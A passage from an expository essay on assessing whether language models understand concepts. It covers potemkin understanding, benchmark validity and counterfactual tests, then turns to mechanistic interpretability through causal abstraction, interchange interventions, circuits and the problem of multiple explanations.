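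So no language model is a complete lookup table. This doesn't damage Block's argument, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. But it does limit what we can infer about real systems from his argument, because a real system that could reply sensibly to everything would have to be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

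Real models could still rely on partial memorisation and shallow rules. Block suggested that a machine might do about as well as most people by combining a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like Weizenbaum's. Real tests are also far smaller than the space of possible conversations, so a model can pass a 1,000-question exam with 1,000 stored answers if the questions were in its training text.

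Right answers are good evidence of understanding only if a system without understanding would probably have got them wrong. Suppose a model that understands a topic would get 95% of ordinary questions right, while a model that relies on stored text and shallow rules would get 90%. One right answer favours understanding by a factor of 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and ten right answers favour it by only about 1.7. Now suppose the figures for some unusual questions are 90% and 20%. One right answer favours understanding by a factor of 4.5, and two favour it by about 20. These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Several research groups have tried to find questions of this second kind.

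### Correct definitions and wrong applications

Examiners usually decide whether a student understands a concept after asking a few questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people but might not for models. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so one well-chosen question will reveal it.

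They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that gives 1 to every correct use of the concept and 0 to every incorrect one, as the interpreter sees it. Let *f*\* be the right interpretation and *F*ₕ the set of all interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* such that, for every *f* in *F*ₕ:

if *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

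A person who gets the keystone questions right must have understood the concept. But a model might have an interpretation that no person has, and could then get all the keystone questions right and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Their main experiment used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly by judging whether something was an example, producing an example under certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models got about 27% of the classifications wrong (guessing would get 50% wrong), and failed 40% of the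 time at producing examples and 40% of the time at editing them. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

These results show that a correct definition from one of these models was weak evidence that it could use the concept. It is harder to say whether people would fail in the same way. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the experiment had no human baseline. This objection is serious because a definition is a keystone only if people who can give it nearly always understand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues support that assumption with examples of mistakes that they think people wouldn't make, but they did not give people the same tasks.

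Another complaint in the post is that the published failure rate for classification, 0.55, is double the proportion of wrong answers. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that a rate of 1 would correspond to guessing. The complaint is fair about readability. But the post also halves the rates for producing and editing examples, which were never doubled, and so makes the models look better than they were.

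Some of the failures may come from the tasks. All seven models made more classification errors on psychological biases than on game theory. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 9% wrong in game theory, where someone can check the answer by calculation, and 41% wrong on biases, where the "right" answer was the majority view of three psychologists about a Reddit post. Some of those errors on biases may be reasonable disagreement. In game theory, two models failed every time they had to produce an example. One task was to invent a table of payoffs with nine outcomes, no repeated numbers, and a set number of outcomes in which neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Many people who understand the idea would make a mistake on that task.

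Another experiment avoids some of these problems because it compares a model with itself. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether what they had produced was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, and o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, did so less than 2% of the time. A high rate of self-contradiction is evidence against the claim that a model has a stable grasp of a concept, whichever of its answers is correct. But the large gap between the two models shows that this is a fault of particular systems, not language models in general.

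Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, tested both people and language models on physics concepts. They presented physical phenomena as abstract patterns on a grid, so that models couldn't rely on familiar wording. GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could describe the same concepts well in ordinary language but scored about 40% lower than people on the grids. The models may have only learned to talk about the concepts, or they may have been bad at reading grids. Yu and colleagues favour the first explanation, because giving models examples in the same format, or training them on it, helped little. That makes unfamiliarity with the format an unlikely cause, but a model could have plenty of practice with grids and still be poor at seeing shapes in them.

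Both studies used models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a replication with the leading models of 2026. So their numbers are a poor guide to current systems, although the methods would work just as well on those systems.

### Do benchmarks measure what they name?

Most claims about what models can do rest on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they claimed to measure, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what they claimed, 32% compared models with people, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare scores.

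The 53% is generous, since it includes papers that only argued that their design was closer to what users want. The reviewers also had to make judgement calls, and when two of them read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Still, the figures would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion that many benchmark makers don't check what their benchmarks measure. An unchecked benchmark may still measure the ability it is named after, but the name isn't evidence that it does.

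Bean and colleagues use the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to show how a respectable test can mislead. The competition doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. That is sensible for students, but a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

One way to check a benchmark is to see whether its scores rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended for psychological tests. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that this check can mislead when applied to language models. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests have nothing else in common. When researchers use standard statistical methods to extract underlying "capabilities" from benchmark scores,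 they often measure little more than the size of the model.

Kearns proposes a method that treats a language model's size as influencing its capabilities, and its capabilities as influencing its scores, with some measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, this method was better than one based on size trends at predicting scores on benchmarks it had not used. This is encouraging, because predicting new scores is harder than fitting old ones. But a capability that predicts scores on further benchmarks may not predict anything outside them.

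### Changing the rules

Testers can also alter a familiar task so that a memorised answer becomes wrong. In base nine, 5 + 6 is written 12, so a model that repeats the usual answer will output 11. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used pairs of normal and altered tasks, with an extra question to check comprehension of the new rule. Models did much worse on the altered tasks, even when they passed the check, but in most cases they did better than chance. This counts against both the view that they had only memorised answers and the view that they had learned fully general procedures.

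The most thorough dispute about such tests concerns analogies between strings of letters. If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? Most people say *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 usually did better than students on problems like this. *Response* (2023) challenged their conclusion by testing GPT-3 on modified alphabets, which it was less likely to have seen in training.

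Lewis and Mitchell (2024) carried out a larger version of this challenge in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. For example, if *e* and *m* swap places in the alphabet and *a b c d* changes to *a b c m*, then *i j k l* should change to *i j k e*. They reordered between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced letters with symbols, and gave the problems to 263 people and three GPT models. They also used grids of digits where the solver has to find a pattern and fill in a blank. The blank was always at the bottom right in the original grids, but could be anywhere in one altered version.

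| Problems | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple letter strings, averaged over all alphabets | 75% | 45% |
| Letter strings with three added complications | 26% | 20% |
| Digit grids, original | 72% | 81% |
| Digit grids with the blank moved | 77% | 48% |
| Digit grids with symbols for digits | 70% | 79% |

When the blank was moved, GPT-4's score fell by 33 percentage points while people's rose slightly, even though the pattern was the same and GPT-4 could always say where the blank was in a simple grid. A system with a general grasp of these patterns would probably not be so sensitive to the blank's position. But replacing digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4's score, so it can't have been relying on memorised sequences of digits.

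Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, had already answered the challenge about alphabets. They argued that solvers have to work out each letter's position in the new alphabet, and that GPT-4 was bad at counting, not at analogy. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs used them to find the letters' positions and did about as well as people. Its mistakes were also similar, with about 46% following a different but valid rule, compared with 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

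This is good evidence that GPT-4 could solve such analogies with a tool for finding positions, but weaker evidence that counting was its only difficulty. Webb and colleagues told the ordinary version to give only its answer, while the version with the tool usually reasoned at length first, so the improvement could have come from the reasoning, the tool or both. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could usually say which letter came next in an altered alphabet, which is nearly all that many of the simple problems require.

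GPT-4 is now an old model, but *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), which compares a range of models on letter strings, still leaves open whether good scores on analogies reflect a grasp of relations or learned statistical patterns.

Newer models have done well on some altered tasks and badly on others. *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) separates two kinds of "what if" question. Suppose a program adds a secret number to whatever the user enters. If the tester says the secret number is 7 and asks what the program prints for 8, the model only has to add. If the tester says the program printed 12 for 5 and asks what it would have printed for 8, the model first has to work out the secret number. The reasoning models o4-mini and QwQ-32B were nearly perfect on coding questions of the simpler kind, but got fewer than half of the harder kind right. Someone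 who tested them only on the simpler kind could easily overestimate how well they met Woodward's criterion of being able to say what would have been different.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about the consequences of a changed premise. Such a question might ask what would happen if ice sank in water. GPT-5.5 came first and Claude Opus 4.7 second, but all six were far from perfect. The models did better on scientific and technical questions, where the consequences follow from more stable mechanisms. Companies have released stronger models since the study came out in August. A low score on long speculative answers is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do, because most people would miss many consequences of sinking ice.

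*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes cases in which models kept using a memorised rule after being told that the rule in a mathematical or logical problem had changed. People make similar mistakes. When psychologists ask how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say "two", even though they know it was Noah. Many still do so after a warning that some of the questions contain mistakes. We wouldn't conclude from this that they don't understand the story. A model that uses the old rule may likewise understand the new one, so a tester should check separately whether it can state the new rule and apply it to a simple case.

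### Competence and performance

Webb and colleagues' defence of GPT-4 relies on the distinction between competence and performance, or what a system can do and what it does in a particular test. Psychologists need this distinction because, for example, a person who understands English will still lose track of a long enough sentence.

But a defender of language models can use it to explain away any failure. The defender can say that a model failed because it was bad at counting. If it fails with a counting tool, the defender can blame an unclear prompt, and if it fails with a better prompt, an unfamiliar format. Sceptics can likewise explain away any success by saying that the model must have seen something similar in training. Chen and colleagues mention a reasonable basis for this suspicion, Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. However,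 if sceptics apply the law to every success without checking the training data or changing the questions, no result could count in a model's favour.

Both sides can avoid this by saying beforehand what they think is hiding or inflating the model's competence, and what should happen when a tester removes it. Here is how that might work for three explanations of the results on analogies:

| Explanation | What the tester changes | What it predicts |
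|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 can do analogies but can't find positions in a list | Supplies the position of every letter, with no extra room for reasoning | The score rises to about the human level |
| GPT-4 can solve grids but has trouble when the gap isn't at the end | Asks it to write out the whole grid before answering | Moving the blank no longer lowers the score |
| GPT-4 succeeds only on problems like those in its training text | Invents new kinds of pattern that are equally easy for people | The score falls sharply while people's stays the same |

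Each explanation could be wrong. The help must also leave the analogy for the model to solve. Telling the model the positions of letters does this, but telling it to move the last letter one place along would give away the answer. Success with a tool is success by an embedded system, so it shouldn't count as a success by GPT-4 alone.

An explanation is also more credible if it accounts for more than one result. Difficulty with counting might explain the failures with reordered alphabets, but it doesn't obviously explain why GPT-4 does so badly when the blank moves in a grid of nine cells. Anyone who wants to excuse that failure needs another explanation, such as the one about gaps, and should test it before relying on it.

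Researchers already try to separate inattention from inability when they test people. Lewis and Mitchell included two attention checks in each session, warned participants about them in advance, and rejected four people who failed. Because inattention hides competence, they needed a way to screen for it that didn't depend on how anyone did on the analogies. They also gave participants a practice problem and showed them the solution, while the models had no worked example. But they tried several wordings of the problems for the models and kept the one that worked best. It is hard to say whether the people or the models benefited more, but a fair comparison would give both the same practice.

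People also fail many of these tests. They got only 26% of the hardest letter-string problems right, and no one takes this as proof that people can't reason by analogy, so it would be inconsistent to treat GPT-4's 20% on the same problems as proof that it can't. GPT-4's scores also dropped after changes that didn't affect people's scores, which is better evidence against it.

Holding models and people to the same standard can still require different exams, because a model may have stored far more past questions than any person could. Examiners would also have to write new questions for a student who could recall every past paper.

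Block noticed that it is hard to talk about competence while judging systems only by their behaviour. A critic of his machine might say that people could in principle converse for ever if it weren't for boredom, limited memory and death, whereas the machine would reach the end of its list. Block agreed, but saying that memory limits what people do with their ability to use language assumes that memory and language are separate parts of the mind, which might be false. Similarly, the claim that GPT-4 can do analogies but can't count assumes that separate parts of the network do the analogies and the counting, and the most direct way to check this is to look inside the network.

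## What must a precise description of a model's computation contain?

An engineer who has a copy of a neural network can read every weight, compute every activation and change any of them. Here is a complete description of a very small network that takes two positive numbers, x₁ and x₂. ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
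y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
output = ½ × (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

Anyone can use these lines to calculate that inputs of 3 and 5 give middle values of 0, 2 and 8 and an output of 5. But few people would see at a glance that the network always returns the larger input. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) uses this network as an example. A similar list for a model with billions of weights would give every output exactly, but no one could learn anything from reading it.

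Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare researchers who study networks to a physicist who can measure and move every atom but would still have to work out why it rains. Researchers want something closer to Wilkenfeld's idea of understanding, a short description from which they can recover a lot of useful information.

### Three levels of description

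In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which people can describe a machine that processes information. The small network illustrates them:

| Level | What it covers | The small network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the machine computes, and why that suits its purpose | Returns the larger of two positive numbers |
| Algorithmic | The steps, and how the machine represents the values it works with | Finds the difference between the numbers, adds it to their sum and halves the result |
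| Implementation | The physical process that carries out the steps | Multiplies and adds on a computer chip, using the weights 1, −1 and ½ |

A description at one level does not fully determine the others. For example, a different network could return the larger number by comparing the two and passing on the larger, and a person could carry out the sum-and-difference method with a pencil.

Behavioural tests give evidence about the computational level, and the weights give the implementation level. The dispute about LOOK-UP and EQUATION, two imagined systems that predict how far objects fall, was mostly about the algorithmic level, because the systems reach their answers by different steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find the algorithms that trained networks use and the parts that carry them out. They need a way to tell true descriptions from ones that are only plausible.

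### Why a matching sequence of states is not enough

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that a system needs to do more to carry out an algorithm than pass through states that match the algorithm's states in the right order, because that condition is far too easy to meet. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. Suppose an algorithm adds 1, 2 and 3 by adding the first two numbers and then the third. It passes through three states: "1, 2 and 3", "3 and 3", and "6". Someone could take a rock that warms up slightly during the morning and label its physical state "1, 2 and 3" at nine o'clock, "3 and 3" at ten, and "6" at eleven. The rock would then meet the condition for carrying out the algorithm, and with other labels it would meet the condition for playing a game of chess.

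The triviality problem is that if computing only means that a system's physical states can be matched to the states of a computation, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The claim that a language model adds numbers would then be true but uninformative.

The philosopher David Chalmers replied that the match must also hold for states that the system could have been in. The labels on the rock cover only one morning. If the sum had started with 4, 5 and 6, the rock would have warmed up in the same way, and nothing about it would have corresponded to 15. Chalmers also required separate parts of the algorithm to correspond to separate parts of the system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that he therefore described a computation's state as a list of components rather than a single label. One part of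 the system must hold *x* + *y*, another must hold *z*, and they must affect each other as the algorithm specifies.

A researcher can change a neural network's activations and run it again to check what it would have done if one of its states had been different. The same check is hard to do on a brain.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction puts Chalmers's demand in a form that researchers can apply to networks. A simple algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when matching interventions on both give matching results. An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation in the network, or to a value in the algorithm, to see how this affects the output.

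The definition uses two translations. One, τ, turns the network's values into the algorithm's values. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Let *L* be the network, *H* the algorithm and *i* an intervention on the network. Then *H* is a causal abstraction of *L* if, for every intervention that ω covers:

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(*i*))

Two procedures must give the same answer. In the first, a researcher intervenes on the network, runs it and translates the result. In the second, the researcher translates the intervention, applies it to the algorithm and runs the algorithm.

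Researchers usually use an interchange intervention to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. They run the network on one input, called the source, and copy some of its activations. Then they run it on another input, called the base, and overwrite the corresponding activations with the copies. The inserted values are therefore ones the network really produces, and the algorithm specifies what they should mean.

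Suppose the hypothesis is that a network adds three numbers in two steps:

p = x + y
output = p + z

Let the base input be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). The algorithm normally returns 6 for the base. In the source run, *p* is 4 + 5 = 9. If this value replaces *p* in the base run, the algorithm returns 9 + 3 = 12. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly carry *p* from the network's source run into its base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12. Neither input adds up to 12, so a memorised answer to either sum can't explain the result.

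One such success is still weak evidence. Each number in this source is exactly three more than the corresponding number in the base, so the activations could carry the sum of any two inputs and the output would be 12. A source of (2, 4, 7) separates all the possibilities:

| What the copied activations carry | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (2, 4, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |
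| x | 9 | 7 |
| y | 9 | 8 |
| z | 9 | 10 |
| x + y | 12 | 9 |
| x + z | 12 | 11 |
| y + z | 12 | 12 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output ÷ swaps tried

A perfect score is 1. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the measure equals ordinary accuracy. A score therefore means little without information about the input pairs. On a yes-or-no task, a useless hypothesis can score about 0.5 by chance.

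Swaps can also separate two algorithms that always give the same answers, which no test of those answers could do. A swap shows that the small network at the start uses how much larger one number is, and not just which one is larger, although Geiger and colleagues describe it as comparing its inputs and choosing the larger. With (3, 5) as the base and (7, 2) as the source, the result of the comparison in the source run is "the first number is larger". If the network only compared its inputs and chose the larger, inserting that result into the base run would make the output 3. In the network, y₁ and y₂ do the comparing, and their values in the source run are 5 and 0. With these inserted and y₃ still at 8, the network outputs ½ × (5 + 0 + 8) = 6.5. The sum-and-difference algorithm also gives 6.5, because it adds the inserted difference of 5 to the sum of 8 and halves the result.

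### Values spread across many activations

In that network, it is easy to tell which units carry the difference. Trained networks usually spread one value over many units and use each unit for several values. Geiger and colleagues give a simple case in which two units carry x₁ and x₂ on axes tilted by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

Overwriting y₁ would disturb both values. To change only x₁, a researcher has to rotate the axes back, make the change and rotate them again. In a real network nobody knows the right rotation beforehand, so a method called distributed alignment search learns one by adjusting it until as many swaps as possible have the effect the hypothesis predicts.

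Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a network that researchers trained to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs contain matching objects or both contain different ones. The obvious algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair match, then compares the two results. The researchers couldn't match these steps to sets of individual units, but they could after rotating the network's activation space.

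Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) also used the method to study the addition of three numbers in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add any three numbers *x*, *y* and *z* from 1 to 10 without error. They then tested each layer for the three numbers separately, for the sum of each pair and for the total. They could find all three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, *x* + *y* fitted better than the sums of the other two pairs. They think this is because a transformer processes text from left to right, so when it processes *y* it has information about *x* but not *z*.

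But in those middle layers none of the partial sums fitted perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues concluded that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, rather than always finishing *x* + *y* at one layer and adding *z* at the next. They therefore built combined algorithms that take different steps depending on the input. A hypothesis that covers more inputs is stronger, but they found that it usually agrees with the network less often.

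The researchers also tested a hypothesis with only one step, in which the activations carry *x* + *y* + *z*. It scored perfectly at every layer, including early layers where the network had not added anything, because they swapped enough activations to copy everything relevant about the three inputs. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence for a hypothesis with no internal structure that could be wrong.

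### What makes an explanation mechanistic

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation of a network is mechanistic only if it meets four conditions. They restate these briefly in a second paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), *Evaluating Explanations*:

- **Model-level:** it concerns the neural network itself, and not the software around it that picks tokens or calls a calculator.
- **Ontic:** it refers to real things in the network, such as particular activations, and not only to convenient idealisations.
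- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows a continuous chain of causes, step by step, from the input to the output.
- **Falsifiable:** it yields predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

The description "These activations carry *x* + *y*, and later layers add *z* to them" can meet all four conditions. "The model got the sum right because it used a calculator" is not model-level. "The model gives the total because its developers trained it to be helpful" explains an answer by its purpose and leaves out the chain of causes that produced it. "Models make more mistakes on longer sums" may be true and useful, but it only reports a correlation.

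The requirement that explanations be model-level has the weakest justification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that it reflects how the field happened to develop, and that a causal account of a whole system is conceivable. They also list it among the field's limits, because people mostly deal with systems that combine a network with tools, prompts or other networks. Chen and colleagues distinguish four levels, including the trained network and the embedded system. A mechanistic explanation supports a claim about the trained network, but further work is needed to support one about the embedded system.

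An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be false. One example is the claim that the small network compares its inputs and selects the larger. This claim is about the network, refers to real units, gives a chain of causes and makes a testable prediction, but the predicted output was 3 and the actual output was 6.5.

Mechanistic explanations often include the claim that some activations represent something, which needs its own standard. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the thing represented, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the thing. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, and some of its activations rise and fall with *x* + *y*. These activations meet the first criterion, but later layers might ignore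 them. If we run the network on (1, 2, 3), replace these activations with those from a run where *x* + *y* = 9, and get 12 as the output, then the network does use them, and in this run they misrepresent 1 + 2 as 9.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Behavioural faithfulness is enough for predicting answers to familiar questions, but someone who holds, like Dr Decode, that understanding depends on internal structure needs explanatory faithfulness.

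### Completeness and minimality

Researchers call a part of a network that connects its inputs to its outputs a circuit. One way to check whether a circuit accounts for some behaviour is to run it without the rest of the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define its error as:

circuit error = 1 − (inputs on which the circuit and the full network agree ÷ inputs tried)

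A description with zero error can still omit part of a network's computation. Suppose a network has two groups of units that each compute *x* + *y*, and later layers use the backup group only when the main group is inactive. A circuit made of the main group and those later layers reproduces every answer, so it has no error. But a description that omits the backup group would wrongly predict that the network stops adding when a researcher switches off the main group.

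A description is complete if it includes everything in the network that contributes to the behaviour. To test this, researchers can remove the same parts from the described circuit and from the full network, and check whether the two still behave alike. They need to try many combinations of parts, because a backup component may have no effect until several others are gone.

A description is minimal if it includes nothing unnecessary. Without this requirement, researchers could achieve completeness by listing the whole network. But removing parts one at a time is a poor test of both minimality and completeness. In the example, removing either the main group or the backup alone leaves the network's answers unchanged, so this test would count both as unnecessary. A part should stay in the description if removing it changes the network's answers once some combination of other parts has been removed.

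### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

All these tests use a sample of inputs. A good enough description of a mechanism can also support a proof about untested inputs. For the small network, the proof has two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, then y₁ is x₁ − x₂, y₂ is 0 and y₃ is x₁ + x₂. Half their total is x₁, which is the larger number. If x₂ is larger, the same reasoning gives x₂. This proof covers every pair of positive numbers, while testing just the pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 would take a million runs.

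Training never produces weights as neat as 1 and −1, so a proof about a trained network has to allow for errors. Suppose each of the six weights in the first layer can be off by up to 0.001. Each middle value is then off by at most 0.001 × (x₁ + x₂). There are three middle values and the network halves their total, so:

error in the output ≤ ½ × 3 × 0.001 × (x₁ + x₂) = 0.0015 × (x₁ + x₂)

For whole numbers up to 100, the error is at most 0.3, so the output always rounds to the right answer and the proof guarantees 100% accuracy. For whole numbers up to 1,000, the error is certain to stay below 0.5 only if the two numbers add up to 333 or less. That is true of 55,278 of the million pairs, so the proof guarantees an accuracy of only about 5.5%. The network may be much more accurate than this, because the proof uses a worst-case error and errors in different weights can cancel out.

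Jason Gross and colleagues proposed proofs of this kind in 2024 and called them "compact proofs". The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee together measure how good an explanation is. Someone who knows nothing about the mechanism can prove a network's accuracy by running every input, but the proof is enormous. A short proof with a strong guarantee is possible only if the description captures some real regularity in the weights, and a false description of the mechanism would make the proof fail. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare four interpretability methods and consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many qualities of a good explanation.

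The approach is hard to apply to language models because a proof of accuracy needs an exact definition of a right answer, which exists for picking the larger number but not for summarising a novel. Small errors also add up over many layers, as they did over a few weights here, and may make the guarantee too weak to be useful.

### Several explanations for one network

A precise description would be less informative if an incompatible one passed the same tests. Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several algorithms can compute it. One checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first is true or only the second is true, and accepts either.

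The network had two middle layers of three units each. Méloux and colleagues searched it in two ways:

| Method | What they tried | What passed perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit, then interpret it | Every circuit in the network, and every consistent way of reading its units as logical operations | 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each |
| Choose an algorithm, then look for it | Two algorithms, matched to every possible set of units | 159 matches, including some for both algorithms |

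Larger networks had more explanations. As the middle layers grew from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These figures overstate how many explanations truly conflict. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they put the same algorithm in different places, but a network might really contain the algorithm twice. Their circuit test also ran each circuit in isolation. Many parts of a network may be able to compute XOR on their own even if the whole network doesn't rely on them, and a test of completeness would reject some of these. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, so there are few cases that could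 expose a wrong explanation. When they trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four tasks.

The matches to algorithms are harder to dismiss, because two different algorithms passed swaps with a perfect score in one network. The problem also extends beyond XOR. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone. *Evaluating Explanations* mentions two research groups that published inconsistent mechanisms for the same model on the same task. Language models do many thousands of tasks with the same weights, which may limit how many explanations fit, but nobody has shown that it leaves only one.

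### Mappings that do the work themselves

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something more general. If there is no limit on how complicated the translation between a network and an algorithm may be, then any algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers interchange interventions, which are the ones researchers use in practice. It needs five assumptions:

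1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to have room for the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The adding network shows why this works. If every input produces a different pattern of activations, a table can list each pattern beside the value of *x* + *y*. A table listing *x* × *y* instead would also be right for every input, even if the network never multiplied anything. For the swaps, the translation only has to replace the activations with others that produce the output the algorithm requires, and by the third assumption such activations exist. The translation then does all the computing, as the labels did for Putnam's rock. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe the theorem as a stronger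 triviality argument. The theorem also applies to Chalmers's reply, because the translated network passes tests about states it could have been in.

The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but Sutter and colleagues found that flexible translations can succeed even when the network does not. They tested Pythia language models on sentences that mention two people and then have one give something to the other. In a sentence where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, the right continuation is "Juana". Models with 31 million and 70 million weights never learned the task, but the researchers matched an algorithm for it to models of every size they tested. The match was perfect even for untrained models with random weights.

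The translation was itself a neural network, and it had evidently learned the task. The earlier experiment on pairs of objects was also repeated. With rotations, the match to the obvious algorithm got much worse in the third layer, which seemed to show where the model stopped keeping the two results separate. With flexible translations, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, so that pattern disappeared.

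A theorem that a translation exists doesn't show that anyone can find it, or that it will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with some names, and it scored low on sentences with other names. It had learned to produce the right outputs for particular names rather than to identify a general step in the network.

### How to choose between explanations

The most common remedy is to allow only simple translations, usually linear ones such as rotations. This restriction makes sense because each unit in a network starts by adding up weighted inputs, so the next layer can easily use a value that researchers can recover with a weighted sum. A measure of the network's own computation should also track the network's ability to do the task. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the scores of linear translations roughly tracked this ability,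 and they came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

But allowing only linear translations could hide real mechanisms. Small networks that repeat sequences of symbols have learned to store them in a way that no linear translation can recover. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which a value that affects the output is stored non-linearly. This is only modest evidence for the restriction, because most researchers have searched only with linear methods, which would probably have missed such a value. Sutter and colleagues favour the linear results in their experiments but say they cannot formally justify the preference.

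Researchers can also run the same search on a network with random weights. If the search scores as well on the random network as on the trained one, the score isn't evidence of what the trained network learned. This check takes little compute and would have shown the problem with the perfect matches for the Pythia models. It doesn't help researchers choose between two explanations that both succeed on the trained network and fail on the random one.

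Preferring the simplest explanation would shorten the list further, but Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough. In their experiments, simplicity did not single out one explanation, and they question whether one more unit is reason enough to dismiss a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring explanations to account for the whole network, including a causal reason for leaving any parts out, and checking them against several criteria at once.

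Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network does implement the unexpected algorithm under a complicated enough translation, but they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. They judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what happens with new kinds of input. For example, if a child judges whether two pairs of shapes or faces match by checking each pair and comparing the results, the child should also manage with arrows that point up or down. A translation built only to fit shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. Researchers have begun to use known mechanisms to predict success and failure on unfamiliar inputs, and such predictions can help choose between explanations that fit existing data equally well.

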